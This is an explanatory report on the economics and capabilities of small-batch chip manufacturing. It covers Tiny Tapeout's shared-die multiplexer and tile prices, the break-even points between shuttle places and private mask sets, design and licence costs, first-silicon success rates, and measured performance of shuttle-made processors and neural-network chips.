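A chip this small has far too few pins to give each of hundreds of designs its own set, so a multiplexer, a kind of electronic switch, connects one design at a time to the shared pins.

Every design has a numbered address. On Tiny Tapeout's second SkyWater chip of May 2026, a version of the game *Bomberman* has address 34. To select it, the user's board resets a counter in the chip's controller to zero and sends it 34 pulses. The controller sends the count over shared wires to all the multiplexer blocks. Each block compares part of the address with its own fixed number. The block that matches uses the rest of the address to select one of its designs, then connects that design to the shared wires leading to the pins.

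The blocks hold every input of the other designs at zero, including the clock. Without clock ticks, an idle design usually does nothing except leak a little current. The blocks also disconnect the idle designs' outputs so that two circuits can't set the same wire to different values.

A mistake in the multiplexer could make every design on the chip unusable, as the fault in Caravel nearly did on Google's first shuttle, so it makes sense to test the multiplexer before selling tiles on a new process. Tiny Tapeout planned two experimental runs on GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process before it opened the first public run in April 2026.

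### What the multiplexer costs in pins, speed and area

Tiny Tapeout's *GPIO pins* lists 26 signal pins for each design: a clock, a reset, eight inputs, eight outputs and eight that can work in either direction. Someone who buys a whole ChipFoundry slot gets Caravel's 38 pins. Having fewer pins matters most for circuits that produce several results at once. In Tiny Tapeout's *Reconfigurable mixed-precision 2x2 systolic MAC array*, a circuit for multiplying small matrices, two results must be sent one after the other over the same eight output pins.

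The pins also limit speed. SkyWater rates them for signals of up to 66 MHz coming in and 33 MHz going out. The shared wiring adds a delay of up to 10 nanoseconds between a pin and the selected design, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Clock*. On one chip, Tiny Tapeout measured up to 20 nanoseconds for a signal to go in and come back out. That is longer than the 15 nanoseconds between ticks of a 66 MHz clock, so a design that keeps its data in an external memory chip has to allow for the delay.

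A circuit can run faster internally if its logic is quick enough. Tiny Tapeout's *Tiny PLL* design, for example, can generate clocks of up to 150 MHz from a 10 MHz input. But the data still has to pass through the pins. A 33 MHz signal can carry 66 million bits per second, so the eight output pins together can deliver at most 66 megabytes per second.

The multiplexer also takes up some of the silicon, so a 10 mm² slot must hold fewer than the 625 tiles that would fit if nothing else were on it. The tile is the smallest unit for sale, so someone with a 200-gate circuit still pays for a whole one.

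### From template to finished board

A student who wants to make her small processor this way starts by copying a project template from GitHub and adding her Verilog. Beginners can draw logic gates in Wokwi, a browser program, instead of writing Verilog. Whenever she uploads a change, GitHub's servers run the open-source tools Yosys and LibreLane, which produce a new layout. If the design doesn't fit, she has to simplify it or pay for more tiles. She must also explain how the design works and how to test it, or the automated documentation check will fail.

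A designer can try a circuit on hardware before committing to a run. Tiny Tapeout sells a €90 FPGA Development Kit, which has an FPGA in place of the custom chip but the same pin layout.

Next she submits the layout on Tiny Tapeout's website, which rejects it if she has used the template for a different process. She can correct the layout until the deadline, but must submit each new version herself. Tiny Tapeout then combines everyone's layouts with the multiplexer and sends the result to the shuttle operator. Designs for one wafer.space run are due on 16 December 2026. Tiny Tapeout stops taking submissions for that run on 7 December, which leaves nine days for this work.

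Tiny Tapeout expects manufacturing to take six to nine months, and assembling, testing and posting the boards can bring the total wait to a year. The student receives a small board that carries the chip and plugs into a larger demo board with switches, lights and a microcontroller. Software on the microcontroller generates the clock and lets her select her own design or anyone else's.

### What a tile costs

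Tiny Tapeout's online calculator gives current prices, which depend on the run, the size of the design and whether it is digital or analog. Individuals can get a lower early-bird price, but supplies are limited and each person can buy only one board at that price.

For a run at IHP that closed in September 2025, Tiny Tapeout charged €50 per tile, €100 per board and €25 for shipping, so a one-tile design with one board cost €175. If the student's processor took up four tiles and she wanted ten copies, she would pay €200 for the tiles, €1,000 for the boards and at least €25 for shipping. The total, at least €1,225, is about a twelfth of the cost of a ChipFoundry slot.

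Tiles are expensive for their size, though. Tiny Tapeout described these prices as similar to those on its old SkyWater runs, where €50 for 0.016 mm² is €3,125 per mm². A ChipFoundry slot costs less than half as much, about €1,500 per mm². The core of a full wafer.space slot costs $619 per mm², or about $1,240 for the amount of logic that fits in 1 mm² on SkyWater's process. A wafer.space quarter slot costs about $3,470 for the same amount of logic, close to the price of tiles. But the slots come with 100 to 1,000 dies, while the tile price doesn't include any chips.

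Even at €50 per tile, the income barely covers the silicon. A chip with 300 tiles would bring in €15,000, about the price of one ChipFoundry slot, and Tiny Tapeout also has to pay its staff. Sponsors have often helped. Efabless' *Tiny Tapeout*, a product page from before the company closed, names Efabless as the project's sponsor, so the subsidy behind the old prices probably came from Efabless. ChipFoundry later sponsored the November 2025 run, and the companies Tillitis and Wit funded the move to GlobalFoundries' process.

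### How many designs, and who makes them

By the time Krupp and colleagues wrote their paper, Tiny Tapeout had helped people manufacture more than 2,000 designs. The runs it has listed since 2022 total about 4,390 designs, but that count includes test runs, resubmitted designs, a run that was probably never finished, and chips still being made.

In 2025 Tiny Tapeout sent 12 chips to three factories, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. One sent in November carried 316 designs and used 98% of the available space, according to its *TTSKY25b heads to ChipFoundry with 316 designs* (2025). If that chip had the usual 10 mm² of user area, the average design took up about 0.03 mm², or two tiles.

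Tiny Tapeout lists seven public runs that closed between January and September 2026, with 1,395 designs in total:

| Foundry | Submissions closed | Designs | Estimated shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHP | 23 March 2026 | 283 | April 2027 |
| SkyWater | 11 May 2026 | 289 | January 2027 |
| SkyWater | 18 May 2026 | 273 | January 2027 |
| GlobalFoundries | 22 June 2026 | 95 | December 2026 |
| GlobalFoundries | 22 June 2026 | 90 | December 2026 |
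| SkyWater | 7 September 2026 | 242 | May 2027 |
| IHP | 21 September 2026 | 123 | September 2027 |

The expected wait is about six months for the GlobalFoundries chips, eight for SkyWater and a year for IHP. These estimates may be optimistic. Tiny Tapeout planned to ship its September 2025 SkyWater chip in April 2026, then moved the date to July. In late October 2026 it still hadn't marked any of its four public 2025 runs as shipped on its list, although all their estimated dates had passed. The list may be out of date.

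Many customers are students. The May 2026 chip with *Bomberman* on it also has traffic-light controllers, slot machines, small processors and circuits for neural networks. Dozens of its designs carry the label of IEEE, an engineers' association that runs chip-design courses. Other designs come from workshops. At Tiny Tapeout's *Chipathon 2026 at Riga Technical University* in October, 90 participants submitted 75 designs. More experienced designers also use the service. Tiny Tapeout's *TTIHP26a wrap up!* describes a processor that can run Linux with external memory chips.

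### Why some chips were only on loan

People who buy a chip from one of the SkyWater runs can keep it. Tiny Tapeout could only lend chips from the two public IHP runs of 2025, and only within the EU and Switzerland, because of the conditions of the German public funding.

Halfacree quotes the loan terms in *Tiny Tapeout Opens an IHP Shuttle for Your Open Source Chip Designs*. The chips remain IHP's property, and IHP may ask for them back after the standard two-year loan. Borrowers may not sell the chips or use them commercially, and they need written permission to lend them to anyone else. The €100 they paid for a board covers the rest of the kit, which they can keep.

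These restrictions may have put people off. The second run, which closed in September 2025, had about 300 tiles for sale but attracted only 81 designs. The next public IHP run, in March 2026, was 96.4% full. But it may have been more popular for other reasons, since Tiny Tapeout's *SwissChips* offered Swiss residents a free place and a free board. Tiny Tapeout had also said it was exploring looser shipping rules for 2026.

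### What a buyer cannot get

Designers who use Tiny Tapeout can't get a chip with only their own design on it or keep that design secret. Under its terms, Tiny Tapeout publishes every design and supplies it to the other participants as part of the shared chip. Designers keep their rights but must use a licence compatible with Apache 2.0, which lets others copy and change the work. Tiny Tapeout can refuse any design, and it excludes those that fall under US arms-export rules or most controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

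Buyers also can't get chips in large numbers. Each board in an order comes with one chip, and Tiny Tapeout doesn't sell bare dies, though it sometimes sells leftover chips. A buyer who needs the chip for her own product can unsolder it from the board, except on the GlobalFoundries runs, where the die is bonded directly to the board and can't be removed.

A thousand boards at the 2025 price would cost €100,000, and Tiny Tapeout probably wouldn't have enough chips to fill the order. It normally receives about 100 chips from a SkyWater or IHP slot. Unless it ordered more for the November 2025 run, fewer than a third of the 316 designs could have had a board each. Tiny Tapeout recommends that customers who want more or bigger chips buy a whole slot from wafer.space.

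## What it costs to go from prototypes to thousands of chips

A full slot from wafer.space comes with 1,000 dies, while most shuttle places come with 20 to 100. A customer who wants thousands more has to choose between buying further places and paying for masks of her own. By either route, *V* chips cost

*F* + *V* × *c*,

where *F* is the non-recurring cost and *c* the cost of each additional chip. Shuttles keep *F* low but make each chip expensive. A private mask set does the reverse, so it becomes cheaper once the order is large enough.

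### From extra wafers to full lots

Fraunhofer IIS sells chips in four order sizes: up to 50 samples from an ordinary shuttle, 100 to 1,000 chips from a shuttle with extra volume, about six wafers made with the customer's own masks, and production lots of 25 wafers.

A customer who wants more chips can ask the foundry to run more wafers with the shared masks. This requires no new masks or layout, but the foundry has to agree, and X-FAB won't use shuttle masks for volume production. The customer also pays for silicon she can't use, about 97% of each extra wafer in the earlier 40-slot example.

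A multi-layer-mask run puts up to four layers on each mask plate, and the designer doesn't have to share the run with other customers or follow the shuttle's schedule. Europractice's *Prototyping & Fabrication Services* puts the saving on masks at about 60%, while Open-Silicon advertised 50%. The customer receives a few wafers, which yield a few hundred prototypes. If the prototypes work, she can use the same masks for low-volume production under certain conditions. Europractice recommends this route for large chips and for customers who want more prototypes than a shuttle provides. But each wafer costs more, so AnySilicon's *MLM* recommends it only for low and medium volumes.

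With a full private mask set, the designer pays for every mask and bears the whole cost of any layout mistake. A full lot of 25 wafers can hold tens of thousands of chips, so after fabrication the designer also needs someone to package them, a quick way to test them, and buyers.

Some suppliers offer a cheaper route for digital circuits by stocking "gate array" wafers with the transistors already in place, so the customer pays only for the masks that add the wiring. Reed (2016), writing for the chip supplier Tekmos, says this takes three to four weeks instead of four months. The circuit has to fit the transistors, memory and pins on the stock wafer. Reed also suggests that a company with several designs merge them into one die and choose during packaging which one to activate. That spreads the cost of one mask set over several products, but the designers have to resolve conflicts between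 circuits that share pins.

### Mask and wafer prices

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) has the fullest set of prices, which dates from late 2016. The team gathered the prices from their own design tools, published figures and interviews with industry experts, and estimated the missing values from the way chip technology scales. Few other sources cover more than one or two nodes.

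Tekmos' *Choosing an Affordable ASIC Technology* gives much lower mask prices, also from 2016. Baas's university lecture slides, *Photomasks*, cite figures that AMD's chief technology officer gave in November 2016. Two later papers use round numbers in cost models: *Flexible Phased Array Sheets* (2023), on thin antennas with custom radio chips, and *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), on chips that each run one fixed language model. The trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor gives an older industry projection for 65 nm. The range of $500,000 to $600,000 at 130 nm comes from the Tech Design Forums article used in the earlier example.

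| Node | Mask set, late 2016 | Other mask estimates | Wafer, late 2016 | Other wafer estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | $105,000 | $35,000 (Tekmos, 2016) | $790 (200 mm) | none found |
| 130 nm | $290,000 | $500,000–600,000 (Tech Design Forums, 2000s) | $2,950 | $2,500 at 90 nm (Lin and colleagues) |
| 65 nm | $700,000 | $400,000 (Tekmos, 2016); $500,000 (*Flexible Phased Array Sheets*, 2023); $1.3–2.0 million (Silicon Semiconductor, early projection) | $3,300 | $2,000 (*Flexible Phased Array Sheets*, 2023) |
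| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $2 million (Baas, 2016); $2–3 million (*The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, 2025) | $7,600 | $4,500 (*The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, 2025) |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | $4 million (Baas, 2016) | $11,100 | none found |

All the wafers in the table are 300 mm across except the one for the 180 nm process. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts a mask set at hundreds of thousands of dollars between 90 nm and 45 nm and more than $1 million at 28 nm. These figures are less precise than the 2016 prices but consistent with them.

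The estimates for 180 nm masks differ by a factor of three, and those for 65 nm by a factor of five. Some of the difference comes from age, since the highest 65 nm figure is a forecast from when the process was new. The number of layers also matters, because a customer who needs fewer layers buys fewer plates. Khazraee and colleagues assumed six layers of metal wiring at 180 nm and nine from 130 nm onwards. The 28 nm estimates agree better, and the 2025 range is no lower than the 2016 price. That is weak evidence that 28 nm masks have stopped getting cheaper, because the 2025 range is an assumption in a cost model rather than a quoted price.

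Finer processes need more masks, but the price per mask rises much faster than the number of masks. A chip needs about 25 masks at 180 nm and 75 at 16 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Photomask Shortages Grow at Mature Nodes*. Dividing the 2016 mask-set prices by those numbers gives an average of $4,200 per mask at 180 nm and $76,000 at 16 nm.

### Where a private mask set starts to pay

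Design work, packaging and testing cost about the same whichever route the customer takes, so this comparison excludes them. For the 20 mm² chip in the earlier example, a private mask set at 180 nm costs $105,000 and a lot of 25 wafers costs $19,750, for a total of $124,750. The lot holds about 36,500 dies, including any that don't work.

At wafer.space, each slot costs $8,000 and includes 1,000 dies. Fifteen slots cost $120,000 and sixteen cost $128,000, so the private run becomes cheaper at about 16,000 chips. This break-even point depends mostly on the price of the masks. With Tekmos's $35,000 set, the private run becomes cheaper at the seventh slot, or at the fifth if the foundry accepts an order for six wafers. Wafer prices matter much less. They have probably risen since 2016 because the older 8-inch lines are nearly full, but doubling them would only move the break-even point from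 16 slots to 19.

A customer who can't use wafer.space reaches that point far sooner. Europractice charges about €18,400 for a chip of this size on the same process. If each place brings 50 dies, the top of its usual range, the private run becomes cheaper at the seventh place, when the customer would have only 350 chips. (These comparisons treat a euro as a dollar.)

At 28 nm, a 20 mm² place on the GlobalFoundries shuttle costs about €250,000 through Europractice. A private mask set and one lot cost $2.44 million, so a private run becomes cheaper once a designer needs ten places. TSMC delivers 100 dies per place on its 28 nm shuttle runs. If GlobalFoundries delivers the same number, the break-even point is about 1,000 chips. It falls to 500 if the masks cost $1 million and rises to 1,300 if they cost $3 million.

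| Chips wanted | 180 nm, wafer.space slots | 180 nm, private masks | 28 nm, shuttle places | 28 nm, private masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $8,000 | $124,750 | €250,000 | $2.44 million |
| 1,000 | $8,000 | $124,750 | €2.5 million | $2.44 million |
| 10,000 | $80,000 | $124,750 | €25 million | $2.44 million |
| 50,000 | $400,000 | $144,500 | €125 million | $2.44 million |

Smaller chips have a higher break-even, because their shuttle places cost less while the masks cost the same. The smallest area GlobalFoundries sells at 28 nm, 4 mm², costs €49,720, and a customer could buy 49 such places before a private run became cheaper. Some foundries charge less per mm² as the area increases. STMicroelectronics lists its P28 process at €12,150 per mm² for the first 2 mm² and €9,100 per mm² from 2 to 10 mm². A 10 mm² design therefore costs €97,100, 22% less than at GlobalFoundries.

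Few customers would buy the same shuttle place ten times. Extra wafers, if the broker sells them, cost much less per chip. A 300 mm wafer from a shuttle of this kind carries about 84 copies of the 20 mm² chip, so at $7,600 per wafer each copy costs about $90. One place plus 11 extra wafers would provide 1,000 chips for about $334,000, a seventh of the price of a private run, although the foundry or broker would presumably add a margin.

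On these figures, buying extra shuttle wafers would be cheaper than buying private masks for up to about 24,000 chips. But that would take almost 290 wafers, with nearly all their area taken up by copies of other designs that nobody had ordered. Fraunhofer IIS supplies no more than 1,000 chips this way. Between that limit and the break-even point, customers buy their own masks because the foundry or broker won't sell them more shuttle wafers, even though those would cost less.

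Multi-layer masks fill part of this gap at 180 nm. A 60% saving would cut the mask set from $105,000 to $42,000. If each wafer cost twice the normal price, the masks and six wafers would cost about $51,500, less than seven wafer.space slots. Those six wafers would hold about 8,800 dies. The full mask set would be cheaper only after 80 wafers, or more than 115,000 dies of this size.

### How many chips small customers order

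Fraunhofer IIS says its small-volume customers order between 200 and one million chips, and about 50,000 on average. That average is well above the break-even at either node, so a project of that size justifies its own masks. But a few orders for a million chips would pull the average up, and many customers may want only a few thousand.

Even an order of 50,000 chips is too small to fill a standard production lot of 25 wafers. Fraunhofer IIS notes that 25 twelve-inch wafers are enough for 250,000 chips of 7 mm² each, so the average customer, who orders 50,000, needs only about five wafers. That customer has to either pay for chips they may never sell or find a foundry that will accept less than a full lot.

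At these volumes, masks are still most of the cost. The radio chip in *Flexible Phased Array Sheets* measures 9 mm² and is made in a 65 nm process. Its silicon costs about $0.27 per chip, but the $500,000 mask set adds $10 per chip in an order of 50,000.

This favours older processes for circuits that can use them. Tekmos compares versions of a digital design with two million gates. The 180 nm version needs a 42.8 mm² die and costs $12.50 per part. The 65 nm version needs only 6.25 mm² but still costs $11.10, so the customer would have to sell about 262,000 chips to recover the extra cost of the masks. Tekmos sells chips on old processes and has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound. It also says that some functions can't be built at 180 nm at any price, such as a DDR4 memory interface, which needs 65 nm.

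### Design software, licences and engineers

Masks can account for most of a chip's non-recurring cost or very little of it. Khazraee and colleagues estimated these costs for four kinds of data-centre chip. For a Bitcoin miner at 16 nm, which repeats one small circuit about 1,800 times, masks make up 88% of the $6.45 million total. For a video converter at 180 nm, they make up less than 5% of the $2.26 million total, and most of the rest goes on engineers, software and licences.

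Licences matter most for chips that have to exchange data quickly with memory or with another computer. Few small teams design these interfaces themselves, because they involve difficult analog circuits. Here are the late-2016 prices from Khazraee and colleagues for the blocks a typical computing chip would need:

| Licensed block | 130 nm | 65 nm | 28 nm | 16 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface to external memory (DRAM) | $275,000 | $300,000 | $515,000 | $875,000 |
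| Interface to a host computer (PCI Express) | $250,000 | $450,000 | $635,000 | $900,000 |
| Clock generator | $15,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Standard cells and memory generator | free | free | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $540,000 | $780,000 | $1.29 million | $1.93 million |

At 130 nm and 65 nm, these licences cost more than the masks. At 180 nm, Khazraee and colleagues found no DDR memory interface for sale, so a designer would have to use an older, slower type of memory that has a free controller.

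Engineers are the other large expense. In San Diego in late 2016, an engineer who wrote and tested circuit descriptions earned about $115,000 a year, and benefits and supplies added 65%. Khazraee and colleagues estimated that a neural-network accelerator would need 30 person-months of this work, at a cost of about $474,000. Layout engineers earned less, but each needed software licences that cost $20,000 a month, about 1.5 times the cost of employing the engineer. Before production wafers, the accelerator would cost $4.3 million at 28 nm and $8.6 million at 16 nm, including masks, licences and the surrounding system.

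A university pays much less, because its students work for little or nothing and Europractice negotiates its software licences. A company usually can't rely on either.

Packaging adds a one-time cost for each design and a further cost for each chip. Designing and tooling a flip-chip package, in which the die sits face down on hundreds of solder balls, cost about $105,000 in 2016. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* assumes $8 per chip for packaging and $4 for testing, for a very large 520 mm² die. At those rates, 50,000 chips would cost $600,000 to package and test, four times the price of the 180 nm masks and wafers in the table above. A small chip in a plain plastic package should cost less.

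The same paper shows how much larger runs reduce the cost per chip. Its 520 mm² chip costs $64 to make at 28 nm, including packaging and testing, if 75% of the dies work. A $2.5 million mask set raises that to $314 per chip in a run of 10,000, $89 in a run of 100,000 and about $66 in a run of a million. These figures exclude design work. If the design cost $2 million, which is plausible given the accelerator above, it would add $200 per chip in the run of 10,000.

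### How often the first attempt fails

Most chips need more than one attempt. In September 2026, Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reported that only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects had achieved first-silicon success, meaning their first version was good enough to go into production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Before that, it stayed between 30% and 33% for years, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*.

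Siemens EDA's survey had 604 participants, 320 of them on custom-chip projects and the rest on FPGAs (executive summary, *2026 Functional Verification Study*, 2026), so the 5% is about 16 people. The sample also included many unusually difficult chips, such as processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators.

Part of the fall since 2022 may come from a change in how Siemens recruited participants. Until then, it used industry mailing lists. From 2024 it used a company that supplies survey participants and screened them for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) therefore warns against treating the two periods as equivalent. The drop from 14.4% to 5% is harder to dismiss because the method was the same for both figures. Harry Foster, who leads the study, says chips now contain more processors, software and security functions, but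 that the survey can't establish which of these changes is responsible.

A student's processor is much simpler, and she may be satisfied with a chip that mostly works, so 5% is probably far too pessimistic for her. A company that plans to sell its chip should still budget for at least one more version. At 28 nm, a fault that affects every layer would cost it another $2.25 million in masks and delay the chip by several months.

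This makes a shuttle useful even to customers who will need their own masks later. Suppose a prototype would reveal any serious fault, and each fault would otherwise force the customer to replace the whole mask set. A €250,000 slot at 28 nm then pays for itself if the chance of a fault is above 11%. For an $8,000 slot at 180 nm, the threshold is 8%. If the customer could fix the fault by replacing a quarter of the masks by value, the thresholds would rise to 44% and 30%. Even the old success rate of about a third implies a risk of about two-thirds, which is above all these thresholds.

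### What open tools and language models save

Open design software removes the licence fee, and at 130 nm and 180 nm the open kits also remove the paperwork. This can save a small team more than the masks cost. At the 2016 price of $20,000 a month, five months of layout software would cost nearly as much as a 180 nm mask set.

Open-source design tools can produce working chips, such as Tiny Tapeout's test chip from the first wafer.space run. But they can also miss expensive mistakes, such as the timing faults in Caravel, and Efabless needed commercial tools as well to fix those. At 28 nm, designers still need a confidential design kit and usually the commercial tools that the foundry supports.

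Language models have made it faster to write the circuit description. In the trial by Krupp and colleagues, school students who had never designed a chip needed only 90 minutes. But their designs were short, at 41 to 126 lines, and the instructors had given the model a template, worked examples and a ready-made circuit for the monitor's timing signals.

The students ran into problems when they turned their descriptions into layouts. The animation of falling leaves worked in simulation but contained Verilog that the software couldn't convert into gates, and the group needed several rounds of corrections. Two designs were too big for one tile, and the model couldn't fix this without an instructor. Krupp and colleagues tested the designs only in simulation and as finished layouts, so the trial doesn't show whether the manufactured chips would work.

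Professional engineers use AI widely, but not yet for all of their work. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using it for verification beyond trials, mostly to find the causes of bugs, write tests and measure how much of the design the tests cover. Only 9.0% say it is broadly integrated into their work. Verification takes up about half of project time, so even a modest improvement there could save more than faster coding would. In the accelerator example, halving the 30 person-months of front-end work would save about $237,000, or 5.5% of the non-recurring cost at 28 nm, while the cost of masks and licences would stay the same.

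### Making chips without masks

A factory could avoid masks by drawing the pattern on each wafer with an electron beam. Every chip on the wafer could be different, and the cost of an order would depend much less on its size. But the beam draws shapes one at a time, which is slower than printing the whole field through a mask in one flash. A 180 nm chip has about 25 patterned layers, so even if the beam took only an hour per layer, one wafer would occupy the machine for more than a day.

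Masks make up so much of the cost of a small order that direct writing could be worthwhile even if it is slow. At 2016 prices, a 180 nm mask set adds $17,500 to each wafer in an order of six and $4,200 in a lot of 25. At 28 nm, the figures are $375,000 and $90,000. In its early projections, Silicon Semiconductor put the mask cost at $8,000 to $20,000 per wafer for orders of 100 wafers at 90 nm and 65 nm. To compete, direct writing would have to cost less per wafer than the masks.

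Multibeam, a California company, speeds up the process by running many miniature electron beams side by side. In mid-2024 it shipped its first system to SkyWater, the foundry behind several open shuttles. Multibeam also promotes the system for narrower jobs, such as adding cuts and holes to a pattern printed by an ordinary machine, or writing a different identity code into each chip. ChipFoundry and Cadence still sell places on shared masks at SkyWater, and neither advertises a maskless alternative.

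Japan's Minimal Fab project shrinks the whole factory instead. Its machines are about 30 cm wide and process half-inch (12.5 mm) wafers one at a time, using a projector that needs no mask. Each wafer fits about a dozen dies the size of a wafer.space quarter slot, which would suit a student who wants ten chips. The circuits made this way have generally had features of about a micrometre or larger, several times coarser than 180 nm. A customer who wants thousands of processors would do better with a mask set on an old production line.

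## What chips made this way can compute

A shuttle chip can run an operating system, control a machine or recognise a spoken word. Matching one data-centre accelerator on the arithmetic behind large AI models would take from about a hundred to several hundred thousand such chips, even if they all ran at full speed.

Many designers publish speeds simulated from a finished layout, before any chip exists. A speed measured on a working chip is much better evidence, because checking a layout doesn't guarantee that the chip will work. Efabless had checked Caravel's layout, but its pins still failed on the first wafers.

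### Processors and programmable logic at 180 nm

KianV, a small computer that can run Linux, takes up a full slot on wafer.space's first run. It uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, and has a memory management unit, the circuit that lets an operating system keep programs out of each other's memory. The 20.1 mm² die has room only for small caches, so Linux sits in 32 MiB of external memory. *Taping Out KianV* (Ansell, 2026) puts the chip's estimated power at about 13 mW.

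KianV's designer booted Linux in a simulation of the chip's individual gates. The simulation took a month to reach the login prompt. The design had also run Linux on an FPGA. But the chips were still on their way to customers when Ansell wrote in June 2026, so these tests are not yet evidence that the silicon works.

A simpler version without the memory management unit does work. Tiny Tapeout's *Silicon proven projects* lists five user confirmations for the copy on Tiny Tapeout's sixth run. Tiny Tapeout gives that version's clock speed as 30 MHz and its maximum tested speed as 34.5 MHz. The processor takes several clock cycles to complete each instruction, so it completes well under 30 million instructions per second, compared with billions for a laptop.

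The same wafer.space run included a small FPGA with 480 lookup tables, each of which can compute any logic function of four inputs. It also has six multipliers and six memory blocks that hold 3 KiB in total. The FPGA is too small for a 32-bit teaching processor like *Wildcat*, which needs at least 1,727 similar logic elements on one commercial FPGA, but a much simpler processor might fit. The designer, mole99, announced in *wafer.space bare dies and CoB have arrived!* that the chips had been delivered, though this doesn't show that they work.

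Hackaday describes a video in which the designer of an unusual processor from that run connects the chip to a breadboard and runs simple programs on it.

### Grids of multipliers

Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which breaks down into many multiplications and additions. Designers often build a grid of multipliers for this. Each multiplier stores a weight, a number set during training, multiplies it by every input that passes, and adds the result to a running sum. By convention, one multiplication and one addition count as two operations.

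SlugTPU, an open-source design on wafer.space's second run, has an 8 × 8 grid of multipliers, 2 KiB of memory for data and 256 bytes for instructions. The run is still in production, so the chip's clock speed has not been measured, but 50 MHz is a reasonable guess based on a smaller grid on the same process. At that speed, the 64 multipliers would perform 6.4 billion operations per second.

Essenceia's *Systolic MAC with DFT* describes the smaller grid, which has four multipliers for 8-bit numbers. The designer chose a 50 MHz clock because the pins could not reliably switch any faster. At that speed, four multipliers could perform 400 million operations per second, but Essenceia claims only 200 million. The likely reason is that the input pins deliver one byte per clock tick and only two multipliers use each byte, so on average half the grid is idle.

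Designs for SkyWater's 130 nm process have similar limits. Tiny Tapeout's *Sky TPU 3x3* passes timing analysis at 83 MHz but works on 4-bit numbers and fetches its weights from an external memory chip. Ecosyste.ms lists a design whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. In simulation, it performs a billion operations per second for every 0.2 mm² of silicon at 50 MHz. Its designer found that doubling the area made it only 50% faster with the same memory bandwidth.

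### A neural network made of logic gates

The neural network in Fieldhouse and Tang's *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) uses no multipliers. Each neuron is a logic function with two inputs, such as AND or XOR. It starts training as a weighted mixture of all 16 possible functions. The software adjusts the weights and then keeps the function with the highest weight, so the trained network translates directly into standard cells. The software can also penalise functions that need large cells. In one test, this reduced the average area of a neuron by 35% and lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 97.7%.

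A network of 72,000 neurons, laid out for SkyWater's process, recognises handwritten digits with 97% accuracy in simulation. It processes 41.8 million images per second at a power of 83.88 mW. That speed and power work out at 2.0 nanojoules per image, but the paper's comparison table gives a much lower figure, 352 picojoules.

It would be hard to feed images to a real chip that fast. Each image has 784 pixels, so even at one bit per pixel the network would need 33 billion bits per second. Caravel's 38 pins can carry about 5 billion bits per second if they all work as inputs at SkyWater's rated speed, which is enough for about 6 million images per second.

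Harder images also need far more silicon. A network that sorts small colour photographs into ten categories would need 9.6 mm² for its cells alone, nearly a whole ChipFoundry slot, and would be right only 59% of the time. Since the network is part of the circuit, retraining it would mean making a new chip.

### Measured chips at 65 nm and 16 nm

University groups have tested several neural-network chips at finer nodes. *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator* (Tunheim, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that also avoids multiplication. It checks 128 logical rules against each part of an image, then adds up votes for each category. Its model takes up 5.6 kilobytes. The chip classifies 60,300 images per second and uses about half a milliwatt. It recognises 97.4% of handwritten digits but only 84.5% of clothing pictures.

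The chip in *SpiDR* (2024), also made at 65 nm, processes signals from cameras that report changes instead of full pictures. It reaches 73.6 billion operations per second, but only with 4-bit weights and when 95% of the inputs are zero. The count presumably includes operations the chip can skip. Scheffler (2026), in *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions*, lists another 65 nm chip, Xavier, which analyses recordings of nerve signals. It reaches 9.6 billion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and has 512 KiB of memory.

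*NeCTAr* (Schmulbach, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a 16 nm chip that a class at Berkeley took from an idea to tapeout in 15 weeks. Intel made it for free through its university shuttle. The chip has four processor cores, and circuits beside the memory that multiply matrices about 100 times as fast as the cores can. Even so, it peaks at 6.02 billion operations per second, slightly less than the estimate for SlugTPU. A chip made on a finer process can still be slow if its designers use most of the area for something other than multipliers.

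Siracusa is much faster. Prasad, Scherer and colleagues designed it for augmented-reality glasses with support from Meta (*Siracusa*, 2023), and TSMC made it at 16 nm. Its peak is 1,950 billion operations per second, but with 8-bit weights it can perform at most about 930 billion at 360 MHz, because each of its 10,368 multipliers handles one bit of a weight at a time.

| Chip | Node | Area | Clock | Operations per second | Operations per joule | On-chip memory | Evidence |
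|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KianV | 180 nm | 20.1 mm² | – | – | – | small caches | Linux in simulation; simpler version works |
| FABulous FPGA | 180 nm | 20.1 mm² | – | – | – | 3 KiB | chips delivered |
| SlugTPU | 180 nm | – | 50 MHz (assumed) | 6.4 billion | – | 2.25 KiB | calculation |
| Fieldhouse and Tang's network | 130 nm | – | none | 41.8 million images | 500 million images | none | simulation |
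| Tunheim and colleagues' classifier | 65 nm | 2.7 mm² | 27.8 MHz | 60,300 images | 116 million images | 5.6 kB for the model | measured |
| SpiDR | 65 nm | 3.1 mm² | 150 MHz | 73.6 billion (4-bit) | 5 trillion | 52 kB | measured |
| Xavier | 65 nm | 6.9 mm² | 250 MHz | 9.6 billion (4-bit) | – | 512 KiB | manufactured |
| NeCTAr | 16 nm | 4 mm² | 400 MHz | 6.02 billion (8-bit) | 132 billion | 320 kB | measured |
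| Siracusa | 16 nm | – | 360 MHz | 1,950 billion (below 8-bit) | 8.84 trillion | about 10 MiB | measured |

The image counts are not comparable with the operation counts, and an operation on 4-bit numbers is much easier than one on 8-bit numbers.

### The distance to a data-centre accelerator

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator from 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, some 300,000 times SlugTPU's estimated speed. This comparison slightly understates what a 180 nm chip can do, because SlugTPU is a small teaching-scale design and a full slot could hold many more multipliers.

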